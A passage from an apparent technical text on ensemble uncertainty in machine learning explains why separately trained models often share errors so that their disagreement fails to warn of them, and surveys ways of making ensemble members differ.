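$$E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is negative if A tends to fail where B succeeds. If A always errs on one twentieth of the inputs and B always errs on a different twentieth, the joint error rate is zero and the members disagree on a tenth of the inputs. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Even without this assumption, a mixed pair's joint error rate is at most the average of the rates for a pair from A and a pair from B, because 2θ_Aθ_B cannot exceed θ_A² + θ_B². Two members from the better procedure may still have a lower joint error rate than the mixed pair.

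### Tasks with many possible answers

The formula for joint errors holds for any number of possible answers, as *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) prove. The formula for disagreement does not, because two members can now both be wrong and still differ. If p_k is the share of members that give answer k, two random members disagree with probability

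$$P(\text{disagree on } x) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Suppose a photograph could belong to any of ten categories and every member gets it wrong, so θ is 1. If their answers are spread evenly over the nine wrong categories, two members disagree 89% of the time. If they all choose the same wrong category, they never disagree, and only in this case does the warning fail. With many possible answers, the concentration of the errors therefore matters as much as their frequency. Eckhardt and Lee counted both cases as failures because they were concerned with programs that have no safe state to fall back on when the versions conflict. The difference is very useful to someone who can pause and call for help when the members disagree.

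In practice, models that get a question wrong tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 language models 305 legal questions with four options each. On questions that models answered incorrectly, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they rarely disagreed with one another. At least one model was right on all but five questions (98.4%), but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes this shortfall to correlated errors. Part of it must also come from giving the weakest models, which were right less than 60% of the time, the same vote as the strongest.

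With free-form answers, disagreement depends on which part of the answers is compared. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven AI systems 32 difficult clinical cases, and all seven failed on 11 of them. On one hip film, all seven missed the same second fracture, so comparing their readings could not have exposed the error. On another case, one system proposed a two-stage operation and another a single-stage operation, but both missed the finding that decides between the two. Neither plan was sound, but a doctor comparing them would have had a warning. On a third case, which was multiple-choice, all seven systems picked the correct option, but three had misread the image, a difference that comparing only the chosen options would have hidden.

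### Numerical predictions

When members predict a number, being right or wrong is a matter of degree, and squared error takes the place of θ. Suppose M members predict f₁ to f_M, their average is f̄ and the truth is y. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived what researchers call the ambiguity decomposition:

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i - \bar f)^2$$

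The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their predictions. The proof splits each member's error into its difference from the average prediction and the average prediction's difference from the truth, then squares the sum and averages over members. The cross terms cancel because the members' differences from the average add up to zero.

Let the truth be 10 and the members' predictions 9, 11 and 13, with an average of 11. The members' squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, which average 3.67. Their squared distances from 11 are 4, 0 and 4, which average 2.67. The ensemble's squared error is the difference, 1. Now add 5 to every prediction:

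| Predictions | Average squared error of members | Spread | Squared error of ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 11, 13 | 3.67 | 2.67 | 1 |
| 14, 16, 18 | 38.67 | 2.67 | 36 |

The ensemble's squared error has grown 36-fold, but the spread has not changed because it is calculated without y. The faulty garden thermometer also leaves the spread unchanged, since it adds two degrees to every curve. Krogh and Vedelsby similarly concluded that the networks in a strongly biased ensemble compute very similar functions, so they agree even on inputs outside the training set.

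The left-hand side of the decomposition cannot be negative, so the average squared error of the members is at least as large as their spread. A wide spread therefore means that this error must be large, but when the spread is narrow, the error may be small or large. Even when the spread is wide, the average of the predictions may be accurate. For example, predictions of 7, 10 and 13 have a spread of 6, but if the truth is 10, their average is exactly right.

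The two-answer formulas are a special case. If a wrong answer is scored as 1 and the correct one as 0, the truth is 0 and the average over a very large ensemble is θ. The members' average squared error is also θ, and their spread is θ(1−θ), half the chance that two members disagree. The ensemble's squared error is θ², the chance that two members are both wrong.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to AI forecasters that assign probabilities to yes-or-no questions. If three of them give an event probabilities of 80%, 85% and 90% and it does not happen, the squared error of their average is 0.72, while the spread is less than 0.002. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the decomposition to many other losses, each with its own way of combining the members' predictions, so the problem is not specific to squared error.

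### Members that all give the same hedged answer

In the examples so far, the members share a mistake. Young's construction shows that agreement can mislead even when every member gives the best answer the data allow. The noiseless version of this construction appeared earlier as the two kinds of input.

Suppose half of all gardens lie in frost hollows, where frost forms on 90% of winter nights, while in the other half it forms on 10%. Daytime readings look exactly alike in both groups. Somebody trains networks on records from a great many gardens to predict the probability of frost each night from a garden's readings that day.

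The networks learn by minimising log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Frost follows in half of the gardens that look alike. For these gardens, a prediction of 90% would have a loss of 0.11 when frost comes and 2.30 when it doesn't, an average of 1.20, whereas a prediction of 50% always has a loss of 0.69. Because 50% has the lowest average loss, every well-trained member predicts it and the disagreement is zero.

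Someone who knew whether the garden lay in a hollow would predict either 90% or 10%. The entropy of either prediction is 0.325 nats (natural-logarithm units), while the entropy of an even split is 0.693 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is epistemic uncertainty, since it comes entirely from not knowing about the hollow. An ensemble that represented this ignorance faithfully would have half of its members predict 90% and half 10%. Its disagreement, by the entropy measure introduced with the two groups of doctors, would also be 0.368 nats.

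Young ran the abstract version of this experiment with the same probabilities. Each training example was a new task with its own hidden value, which represented the hollow, and twelve uninformative coin flips, which represented the daytime readings. Ensembles of eight small networks had an average disagreement of 0.231 nats after ten training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 throughout. The early disagreement reflected the networks' random starting weights, so it was no better founded than the late figure.

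The 50% forecast is calibrated, since frost follows half the time, and a user can see from the probability that the outcome is uncertain. But because the members don't disagree, the standard calculation classes all 0.693 nats of uncertainty as aleatoric, which misleads the user into concluding that more data would be useless.

That is true of further daytime readings, as it was of the kind-0 examples. In another of Young's constructions, extra data of the familiar kind even raised the epistemic uncertainty slightly, from 0.0115 nats with two observations to 0.0145 with 32. Observations of the other kind reduce uncertainty quickly. A record of one night in the garden would cut it from 0.368 nats to about 0.146, and Young's upper bound for ten nights is 0.006.

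Ordinary data collection could include those observations by luck, but only if they are common enough. If one record in 10,000 is made at night, a collection of 5,000 records from the garden has about a 61% chance of containing no night records. Young proves that the number of records needed grows in inverse proportion to the share of useful ones.

The collapse theorem generalises the result. For any number of members, disagreement tends to zero as training continues, while the epistemic uncertainty does not change. The theorem assumes that the networks can represent the best hedged prediction, that only this prediction minimises the loss averaged over all the tasks that could arise, and that training approaches that minimum from almost any seed. It also assumes that the measure of disagreement is bounded, changes smoothly with the predictions and equals zero when they coincide, as is true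 of the usual measures for classifiers.

Whether an ensemble meets the first two assumptions depends on its training data. They fit best when networks, like Young's, train on a practically endless supply of fresh tasks and so cannot memorise the answers. The five curves fitted to one garden's daytime readings fail the first assumption, because no label covers midnight and countless curves have the same lowest loss. Their spread follows the earlier formula for starting weights that training does not change. An ordinary classifier falls between these two cases, as Young also says of practical ensembles. If its training set holds many conflicting labels for inputs that look alike, and training stops before the network memorises them, the members will all learn roughly the same proportions of each label and agree. If training continues until every label fits, the loss no longer determines a single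 prediction and the theorem does not apply.

Even when the assumptions of Young's theorem fail, an ensemble's members may not disagree usefully. In the graph-network ensembles of Vieira and colleagues, the members ended with different weights but nearly the same function, because averaging over neighbouring nodes smooths away differences. When the test inputs differed from the training data, errors grew but the members still agreed, and the ensemble's probabilities scored less than 3% better than a single network's. A user who saw only the small spread could not tell whether it came from this smoothing or from the hedging in the theorem.

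## When members trained on the same data make the same mistakes

Several things can make nearly all members err on an input, so that its failure probability θ(x) is close to 1. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two ways in which a model with good test scores can fail in use. In a structural failure, the training data favour a wrong rule, so identically trained models should all have the same defect. In an underspecified failure, several rules fit the data about equally well, and the seed determines which one a model learns. Disagreement can warn only of underspecified failures. Even then, disagreement may stay low, because the training method, architecture or network size can lead all members to the same wrong rule when the data allow a better one.

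### Wrong labels and missing cases

When annotators mislabel every example of one kind, the mistake affects every member of the ensemble. If they label every wolf in snow as a husky, no member has a correctly labeled wolf in snow to learn from. Random mistakes do less harm because, even if one wolf in twenty is mislabeled, the great majority of wolves still have the right label.

Correct labels can also teach a wrong rule when the data lack the cases that would contradict it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a study by Winkler and colleagues of a network for diagnosing skin lesions. The network relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so even the most accurate possible model of such data would use the ink. More photographs of the same kind or more random seeds would not change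 that. When the network is used for diagnosis, though, it receives the photograph before anyone has marked the lesion.

Varying only the random seed between members is a poor way to expose such gaps, because all members learn from the same data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that disagreement in such an ensemble comes only from randomness in training, not from randomness in data collection. Training members on different resamples would reflect some of the randomness in data collection, but resampling cannot add cases that nobody recorded.

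An ensemble's noise estimate can include its own error where examples are few but not absent. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained a deep ensemble on a synthetic curve. The curve oscillates steeply on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data are noisy and most of the examples lie. Each member predicted a value and the variance of the noise around it. Regularization, which discourages complicated fits, kept the ensemble from recovering the oscillations on the left. Disagreement there stayed low, and the noise estimate was too high.

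The noise estimate rises because a member fits it to the squared gaps between its predictions and the labels. If a curve is 2 degrees off and the readings scatter around the truth with a variance of 0.25, the member learns a noise variance of 2² + 0.25 = 4.25. A user who trusted the breakdown would conclude that the outcome was unpredictable, even though a better fit would have predicted it well.

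Members that are too smooth miss the training labels themselves, all in the same direction, so their shared error is visible in the training data. If the labels come from a faulty garden thermometer, neither the spread nor the estimated noise rises, and the predictions also match test readings from the same thermometer. The error shows up only when the unanimous predictions conflict with an independent source, so somebody has to relabel a sample of the inputs on which the members agree. When the training data lack certain cases, the error rate jumps for all members together on test data from elsewhere, such as a clinic that photographs lesions before marking them.

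### A shortcut that is easier to learn than the true rule

Members can also share an error when the data contain everything needed to avoid it. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied how strongly networks favour the simplest feature that predicts the label. In their example of telling swans from bears, a rule that uses only colour needs a single straight boundary and fails mainly on polar bears, while a rule that uses shape needs a more complicated boundary but could be almost perfect. They define a feature's simplicity as the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone.

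Shah and colleagues trained networks with four different architectures on images that each stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph. One class had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck. A network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy, but the four trained on the stacked images reached 100% using only the digits. Shuffling the digits among the images left these networks' scores unrelated to the labels, while shuffling the photographs had no effect. Given a zero above a truck, all members of an ensemble of these networks would confidently classify the image as "car".

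In the ensemble test, the simple feature gave the correct class for only 75% of inputs, while many other, more complicated features each determined the class completely. Every network used the simple feature anyway. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy because their members misclassified the same inputs.

In a second dataset, all features were equally simple and equally reliable, and networks with different seeds relied on different features. Each network still scored only about 75%, this time because the training set was small, but ensembles of five and ten improved accuracy by roughly 15% and 20%. Single networks scored about the same on both datasets, so their scores could not be used to predict which ensemble would help.

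Shah and colleagues built these datasets to isolate the effect, and they only conjecture that it extends to natural data. Later evidence from language models is less extreme. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times with different seeds, then trained each copy 20 separate times to judge how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, the models' scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. To test for reliance on gender stereotypes, the researchers took sentences about people in many professions, such as a doctor walking, and measured whether each model rated them as more similar to the same sentence about a woman or about a man. The correlation between these results and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. The seed changed how much a model relied on the stereotype, but even the least affected models relied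 on it somewhat. An ensemble of these models would disagree about part of this bias, but its members would share the rest.

A user can detect a shared shortcut by repeating the shuffling test. If shuffling one feature among the inputs ruins every member's accuracy and shuffling the other features changes nothing, all the members depend on that feature. But someone has to suspect the feature before they can test it.

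### A change that the members do not use

A slippery floor can look the same as a dry one in a camera image. The difference is in how objects move from one image to the next. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested whether an ensemble would give a robot any warning of such a change.

Their task, Push-T, is a simulation in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a surface. An image network with fixed weights converts each video frame into a long list of numbers. A smaller network, the predictor, uses the lists for the last three frames and the pusher's action to predict the next list. It receives the pusher's position and velocity directly, but information about the block comes only from the images. The ensemble consisted of three such predictors. Khan and Šiljak trained a separate readout to convert a predicted list into a position for the block, so they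 could measure errors in pixels against the simulator's true position.

They compared 200 runs with runs that were identical except for a change partway through. The table gives the ratio of changed to unchanged runs for predictions one step ahead.

| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Friction coefficient raised from 0 to 2 | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
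| Block shoved by 80 pixels, at that step | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |
| New lighting, same physics | no change | × 1.13 |

Disagreement at the moment of the shove is uninformative because the predictors' input does not yet reflect the shove. Two steps later, when the input did reflect it, disagreement was 0.74 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. The harmless change of lighting raised disagreement more than any of the physical changes did.

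The block also slides about twice as far on the slippery floor, which might have distorted the comparison. But in normal runs disagreement rises with the distance the block moves, so the extra movement should have raised it. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps on which the block had moved similar distances, disagreement still fell by 14% to 45%. Disagreement also seemed to fall as they raised the friction in steps, but most of that fall disappeared when they used the same check to allow for the block moving less.

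To find out why the warning failed, they tested whether the fixed image network had lost the relevant information and found that it had not. Given one slippery run and one normal run, a small classifier that received the same three frames as the predictors told them apart correctly 77% of the time. For the change in lighting, it was always right.

They then replaced the two earlier frames given to the predictors with copies of the current one, which removed all sign of movement. On the slippery floor, the block typically travelled 46 pixels over those three frames, so this deleted the evidence that the floor had changed. The predictors' errors rose by less than 3%, and their disagreement barely moved. When the earlier frames were instead replaced with frames from a different run, errors rose by between 6% and 65%, and disagreement by about a quarter. The predictors therefore used what the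 earlier frames showed but almost nothing about how the block had moved between them.

Training did not require them to do otherwise. Friction never varied in the data, and the block moved only while the pusher was touching it, so the current frame and the action nearly determined the next frame. The slippery floor was therefore another case missing from the training data, with the added problem that the members had learned to predict without using the evidence of it in their input. The July curves, by contrast, could not respond to January because their input did not include the date. Khan and Šiljak argue, but did not test, that a more varied ensemble would not help, because no member uses the information that could make its predictions differ. Their explanation accounts better for why disagreement did not rise than for why it fell.

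Disagreement was useful in the setting the predictors were trained for. When they predicted one step ahead on familiar physics, it had a rank correlation of 0.56 with physical error. When they predicted a longer sequence from their own outputs, as a robot does when planning, the correlation dropped to 0.22 by the fifteenth step.

The study covers one task and one type of model. Its ensemble had only three members, each trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model they copy, which left their errors more than twice as large. The published model also did no worse without motion, so short training does not explain why the members ignored it. But the published model is a single network with no disagreement to measure, so the fall to 0.77 comes only from the three weaker models. The readout is also imprecise, since its typical error is 4.8 pixels and the typical measured error is 7.9.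 Correcting for the readout's bias increased the effect of the slippery floor to 3.04 times the normal error.

The robot filter of Seo and colleagues, which blocks movements when predictions diverge, depends on a similar signal. Khan and Šiljak do not claim that the filter fails, but its users could borrow their test with the copied frames. If removing the evidence of a change from the input leaves every member's prediction unchanged, disagreement cannot warn of that change. A robot can also compare each prediction with the frame that then arrives. That comparison flagged 85% of the runs with a shove, while disagreement flagged 6%, but the comparison comes one step too late to prevent the movement.

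### Networks that average over neighbours

In graph networks, the architecture limits how much members can differ. The members that Vieira and colleagues trained made similar predictions despite having different weights. Averaging those weights generally produced a worse network, which would be surprising if the members had been near-copies.

The ensembles brought correspondingly small gains. In image benchmarks, an ensemble typically assigns about 20% more probability to the correct answer than a single network. In these graph classification tasks the gain was below 1%, and in regression it was typically about 5% and at best 14%. Going from five members to ten made little difference. Even the regression gains came mostly from averaging the predictions, since they largely remained when Vieira and colleagues replaced the ensemble's uncertainty estimate with that of one randomly chosen member.

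Their explanation uses the energy of a set of predictions, which is the sum of the squared differences between linked nodes. Take three nodes in a row. The outer two are training nodes with labels 0 and 2, which every member fits exactly, and a member predicts m for the middle one. The energy is m² + (2 − m)². It has its minimum of 2 at m = 1, and a prediction that differs from 1 by δ adds 2δ². If the members' average energy is at most 2.5, only 0.5 is left over for such differences, so the variance of m cannot exceed 0.25. When members fit the training labels exactly, the general bound is

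$$V \le \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

where V is the variance between members summed over all nodes, ρ is the limit on their average energy and E_min is the lowest energy that fits the labels. The number λ is large when every node has a close connection to the training nodes. In the example it is 2. With nine unlabelled nodes in the row instead of one, it would be about 0.1, and the same spare energy of 0.5 would allow a total variance of about 5.

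Averaging over neighbours tends to keep the energy low, which limits how much the members can disagree. This is harmless if the true values are also smooth, but if they change sharply from one node to the next, the members can all agree on a smooth wrong answer. The bound suggests that ensembles should differ more on data in which linked nodes tend to be unlike each other, and the regression dataset of that kind had the largest gain.

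Averaging is only part of the explanation. On the road network, a Bayesian graph network of the same family, which samples many sets of weights around one solution, scored slightly better than a constant forecast that ignores the input, while the ensemble scored far worse than that forecast. The bound doesn't account for how training proceeds, so it can't explain this difference. Scoring worse than a constant forecast is a clear sign of trouble. Scoring barely better than the ensemble's typical member is a milder sign, because the gain from averaging depends on disagreement between members.

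### Larger models

Disagreement also tends to shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, begins with an easily explained case, taking 24 image classifiers and treating groups of them as single members. Averaging twelve networks cancels most of the chance variation among them, so two groups of twelve differ much less than two single networks do. As the groups grew, they disagreed less on photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in training, and disagreement became a slightly worse way of detecting these photographs. Disagreement also falls with larger groups of random forests, which are not neural networks.

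Kirsch suggests that a wide network may itself work like an ensemble, because its layers average over many internal units, so an ensemble of wide networks would be an ensemble of ensembles. In his experiments with handwritten digits, widening the networks reduced the disagreement among ten members while accuracy stayed about the same. Disagreement also fell on pictures of clothing, but it separated clothing from digits slightly better in the wider networks, because disagreement can rank inputs correctly even when it is lower overall. Fellaji and Pennerath, whose experiment Kirsch reproduced, found that detection became significantly worse with width when they trained on small colour photographs. Width therefore reliably lowers disagreement, but its effect on detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on the data.

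Kirsch looked for the hidden ensemble by switching off parts of one very wide network in ten ways, chosen so that the ten resulting networks still classified the training digits well but differed as much as possible. These networks recovered most of the disagreement of a separately trained ensemble, but this is weaker evidence for a hidden ensemble because he selected them for being different. As a group, they also detected clothing less well than the intact network did with its own entropy. Kirsch says the results do not prove his explanation.

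He also links the effect to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which, he writes, all starting points lead to the same function. The formula for wide networks given earlier does not imply that, because it retains each member's random starting function f₀ away from the training data. Members would agree completely only if those starting functions also vanished.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give the fall in disagreement a less alarming reading. They split the average loss of the members, L̄, into parts. E is the loss that would remain even with perfect knowledge, and L_ens is the loss of the combined prediction:

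$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{ens}) + (L_{ens} - E)$$

The left-hand side is the members' avoidable loss. The first bracket is their spread, the part of that loss that disagreement reveals. The last bracket is the part that disagreement misses, including the errors that the members share. This equation is the language-model counterpart of the ambiguity decomposition.

Both disagreement and invisible error shrink as models grow, but invisible error shrinks faster. In one family of models trained on web text, disagreement fell in proportion to the number of weights raised to the power −0.162, and invisible error to the power −0.240. A model ten times as large would therefore have about 31% less disagreement and about 42% less invisible error. If disagreement had made up a fifth of the avoidable loss, its share would rise to about 23%. Low disagreement in a large model is therefore not evidence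 that a larger share of its error is hidden. The estimated shares depend on E, which nobody can observe directly, and they are averages over text, so they do not show where the shared errors are. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that models still disagreed more on specialised material, such as chess games and formal proofs, than on web text, and that members differ less when they share more of their training before separating.

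If disagreement falls on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs as models get larger, with no matching change in accuracy, that suggests a size effect. An alarm threshold chosen for a smaller model will then miss cases when applied to the larger one, even if disagreement still ranks inputs as well as before.

### When different seeds do expose a problem

The clearest example in D'Amour and colleagues' study is a standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and remains infectious for D days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the case counts determine only that difference. If it is 0.15 per day, a β of 0.25 with ten infectious days fits the data, and so does a β of 0.65 with two. At the peak, about 23% of the population is infected at once in the ten-day version and about 3% in the two-day version. The version the program returns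 depends on the starting values, so runs that fit the early data equally well diverge widely later, and their spread is a correct sign that the data do not settle the forecast.

The same thing happened with image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. Their test accuracies were all close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and settings, two networks gave different answers for 51% of the photographs, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet photographs from the same classes.

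That is a useful warning about ObjectNet as a whole, but it does not reveal many of the individual errors. The average network was right on only 25.9% of the photographs, so two networks can both have been right on at most 25.9%. They agreed on 49%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%, which is at least 47% of the photographs they agreed on.

D'Amour and colleagues tested ten networks that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random starting weights of their final stage of training. Their performance varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. Two of them were almost equally well calibrated on every familiar camera, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. A hospital that had tested only one of these networks, and only on familiar cameras, could not have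 known that the starting weights mattered.

### What decides whether members diverge

Members diverge on a new input if the training data are consistent with several rules, chance leads different members to learn different rules, and those rules give different answers for that input. The early epidemic data meet all three conditions. In the ink example, the data don't leave the rule open, because a model that ignored the ink would score worse on the training data. In the stacked images, the data do leave the rule open, but the seed doesn't affect which rule a model learns, since training always leads it to use the digits. On the slippery floor, any differences between the predictors had little to do with the block's motion.

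Shah and colleagues' two ensemble tests come closest to a controlled comparison. Both used the same kind of network and random variation, and single networks were about equally accurate, but using different seeds helped only in the test where no feature was simpler than the rest. The datasets also differed in how noisy their features were, so simplicity may not be the only reason. Outside such constructed data, the two kinds of failure usually occur together. The BERT models shared part of a bias and differed in the rest, and the ImageNet networks shared many of their errors on the photographs that made them disagree most.

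Success on one kind of unfamiliar input is therefore weak evidence of success on another. Khan and Šiljak note that the standard tests of uncertainty change the inputs, for instance by corrupting images or moving to a new city, but not the rule that connects inputs to outcomes. Their own ensemble responded to the change of lighting, which also changes only the inputs, so it would have looked promising in such a test.

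No theory yet predicts, from a training set, an architecture and a new input, whether separately trained members will make the same mistake. Shah and colleagues can count the pieces of a boundary because they built the features themselves, but a natural photograph comes with no list of features to rank. Vieira and colleagues' bound gives only a ceiling on disagreement, and it requires a limit on the energy of the trained networks' predictions. Young's collapse theorem covers only training that drives all members towards one best prediction. The theory of very wide networks predicts the spread at an individual input, but the size of a shared error also depends on the true answer there. Jiménez and colleagues point out that, without access to the truth, no method that estimates uncertainty from a distribution over predictions can include the bias that all the predictions share.

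## Choosing how to make the members differ

Members trained on the same data can inherit the same wrong labels and missing cases, rely on the same shortcut, or share an architecture that limits what they learn. Their disagreement can reveal an error only if something that causes the error varies between them. The ensembles that need the fewest resources vary only the seed, while those that need the most also vary the source of the data.

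### New seeds, and how much of the network to share

Training each member from a new seed takes no design work, but every member needs its own training run. Disagreement between members that differ only in their seeds can expose only errors that depend on the starting weights or the order of the examples.

Many builders save most of that computation by having the members share a trunk, one large network that converts the input into a list of numbers. Each member is a small "head" that makes its own prediction from the list. If the trunk discards some information, no head can use it.

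Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured the effect of sharing weights in an ensemble that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. In the published version, five heads share one trunk, so the members have 89% of their weights in common. Singh trained both shared-trunk ensembles and ensembles of separate networks, then compared their errors with their spread on forecasts of up to a hundred steps. Separate networks were roughly half as overconfident, with a ratio of error to spread that was lower by a factor of 2.0 on four test trajectories and 1.8 on a larger set of twenty. Even one step ahead, however, their squared error was 2.6 times what their spread implied. The separate networks also had 3.5 times as many weights. When Singh matched the sizes, the gain was again about 1.8, but the test was too small to distinguish it from chance.

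Another improvement needed no retraining. The published program feeds the average of the five predictions back to every member at each step, which repeatedly pulls their predictions together. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation at a hundred steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, still below the 68% expected from a calibrated ensemble.

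### Different subsets of the data

Members can also learn from different parts of the training set. One method draws a random resample for each member, which leaves out about 37% of the examples. Resampling works well for decision trees, but *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) notes that it more often harms ensembles of neural networks.

The other common method is cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and trains each of five models on a different four of them. It was designed to test a model on data it was not trained on. nnU-Net, a popular program for outlining organs and tumours in medical images, runs it by default, so its users get five members without training any extra models. Each example is missing from exactly one member's training data, so the members may disagree where a prediction depends on a few examples.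 But splitting the data cannot add a missing case or correct a systematic labelling mistake.

*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) compared five cross-validation members with five members that differed only in their seeds, using the same network for both. The data were MRI scans, CT scans and photographs of the retina, each outlined by several experts. The two ensembles were about equally accurate. The seed ensemble's predicted probabilities were closer to its actual accuracy, with an average gap 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points smaller. Its disagreement was also slightly better at ranking the cases that went wrong, though none of those differences was statistically significant. On two of the three datasets, the cross-validation ensemble's uncertainty matched the experts' disagreements slightly better. On unfamiliar images, neither ensemble was consistently ahead.

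The seed members trained on all the data, while each cross-validation member trained on only 80%. The comparison supports using seeds when the aim is to catch failures, but it doesn't separate the effect of using different subsets from the effect of using smaller subsets. Readers of other studies may not know which kind of ensemble those studies used. Kirscher and colleagues found that seven of ten studies that reported a "deep ensemble" had used cross-validation.

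### Fixed random functions

Different seeds sometimes produce too little variation, as with the learner that has received only zero rewards and predicts zero everywhere. Osband and colleagues' randomized prior functions add variation that training cannot remove. Each member gets a second network with random weights that never change, and its prediction is the sum of both networks' outputs. Training adjusts only the first network until the sum fits the labels.

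In the garden, one member's fixed function might add 6 degrees at half past eleven and another's might subtract 4. Each member's trained curve cancels this amount, because the sum of the curve and the fixed function must match the readings. At midnight there is no reading to match, so the fixed functions can make the members' predictions differ.

For the linear model described earlier, the effect is easy to calculate. If the starting weights have variance α² and the fixed weights have variance β², the members' variance at an input x becomes

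$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = (\alpha^2 + \beta^2)\,\lVert P_N x \rVert^2$$

The fixed functions increase the spread wherever the members already differed. They do nothing at the input (3,0), where all members extended the same straight line, because P_N x is zero there. Fixed functions of another shape could separate the members even at that input, but the builder has to choose the shape. The builder also has to choose β and can't use the training data to check whether that choice is right. The additional computation is modest, since the additional networks need evaluating but not training.

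### Different settings and architectures

A builder can vary the training settings, such as how far each step moves the weights, or give each member a different architecture. This can expose errors that come from the training method or the network's design, although all members still learn from the same examples.

The theoretical case comes from research on software. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods, for example in different programming languages. Littlewood and colleagues explain that the covariance formula given earlier comes from this extension. Under that formula, programs written by two different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

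Suppose method A errs with probability 8% on half of the inputs and 2% on the other half, while method B has the opposite pattern. Both err 5% of the time on average, so independent errors would coincide on 0.25% of inputs. Two members built with method A err together on 0.34% of inputs, but one built with A and one with B err together on only 0.16%.

Littlewood and Miller also considered systems that fail only if every program fails. If the methods are otherwise equally good, the best design spreads the programs over them as evenly as possible. With five programs and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. In a two-answer task, a warning raised by any disagreement fails in the same way, because it misses an error only when every member is wrong. The rule doesn't extend to majority votes, where three programs written by three methods can do worse than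 three written by one. The two most accurate methods also don't always make the best pair, because two less accurate ones may fail together on fewer inputs.

These results show what is possible, but not whether two real methods have opposite weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative correlation from another experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues call "rather a contrived one".

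For neural networks, changing the architecture often does little to make the members differ. Faghih and colleagues tested ten kinds of land-cover classifier, and all shared a blind spot. Abe and colleagues assembled 1,477 mixed ensembles, each with four image classifiers of similar quality. These generally did slightly better than four copies of one architecture, but the strongest networks made nearly the same predictions whatever their design. Using stronger networks improved an ensemble more than mixing architectures did. However, Abe and colleagues judged ensembles by the quality of their predictions, and the ensemble that predicts best may not be the best at warning of unfamiliar inputs. With language models, builders can pair models from different families.

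Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) tested disagreement as a warning in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. They trained ensembles of five on ImageNet, changing only the last two layers of a shared pretrained network, and scored how well each ensemble separated familiar photographs from ones of unfamiliar categories. The score is the chance that a random unfamiliar photograph is rated more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. On one collection of unfamiliar photographs, disagreement scored 0.589 between members trained from different random seeds and 0.889 between members with varied settings. A single network's confidence scored 0.909, so disagreement did not justify the extra members here. The confidence of the varied ensemble's averaged predictions scored slightly higher, at 0.923.

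### Training members to disagree on unlabelled inputs

None of these methods prevents all the members from learning the same shortcut. Two methods introduced in 2022 address that problem by training members to fit the labelled examples while giving different answers on a separate set of unlabelled inputs. They are D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues), and DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn).

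Lee and colleagues illustrate the idea with cows and camels. In the labelled photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a rule based on the animal's shape and a rule based on the background both fit perfectly. If the background is easier to learn, every member of an ordinary ensemble will use it, and all of them will call a cow on sand a camel. D-BAT tries to prevent this in three steps:

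1. Train the first member on the labelled photographs in the usual way. It learns the background rule.
2. Run it on unlabelled photographs that include cows on sand and camels on grass. It gives a cow on sand a 5% probability of being a cow.
3. Train a second member on the same labels, with a penalty for agreeing with the first member on the unlabelled photographs.

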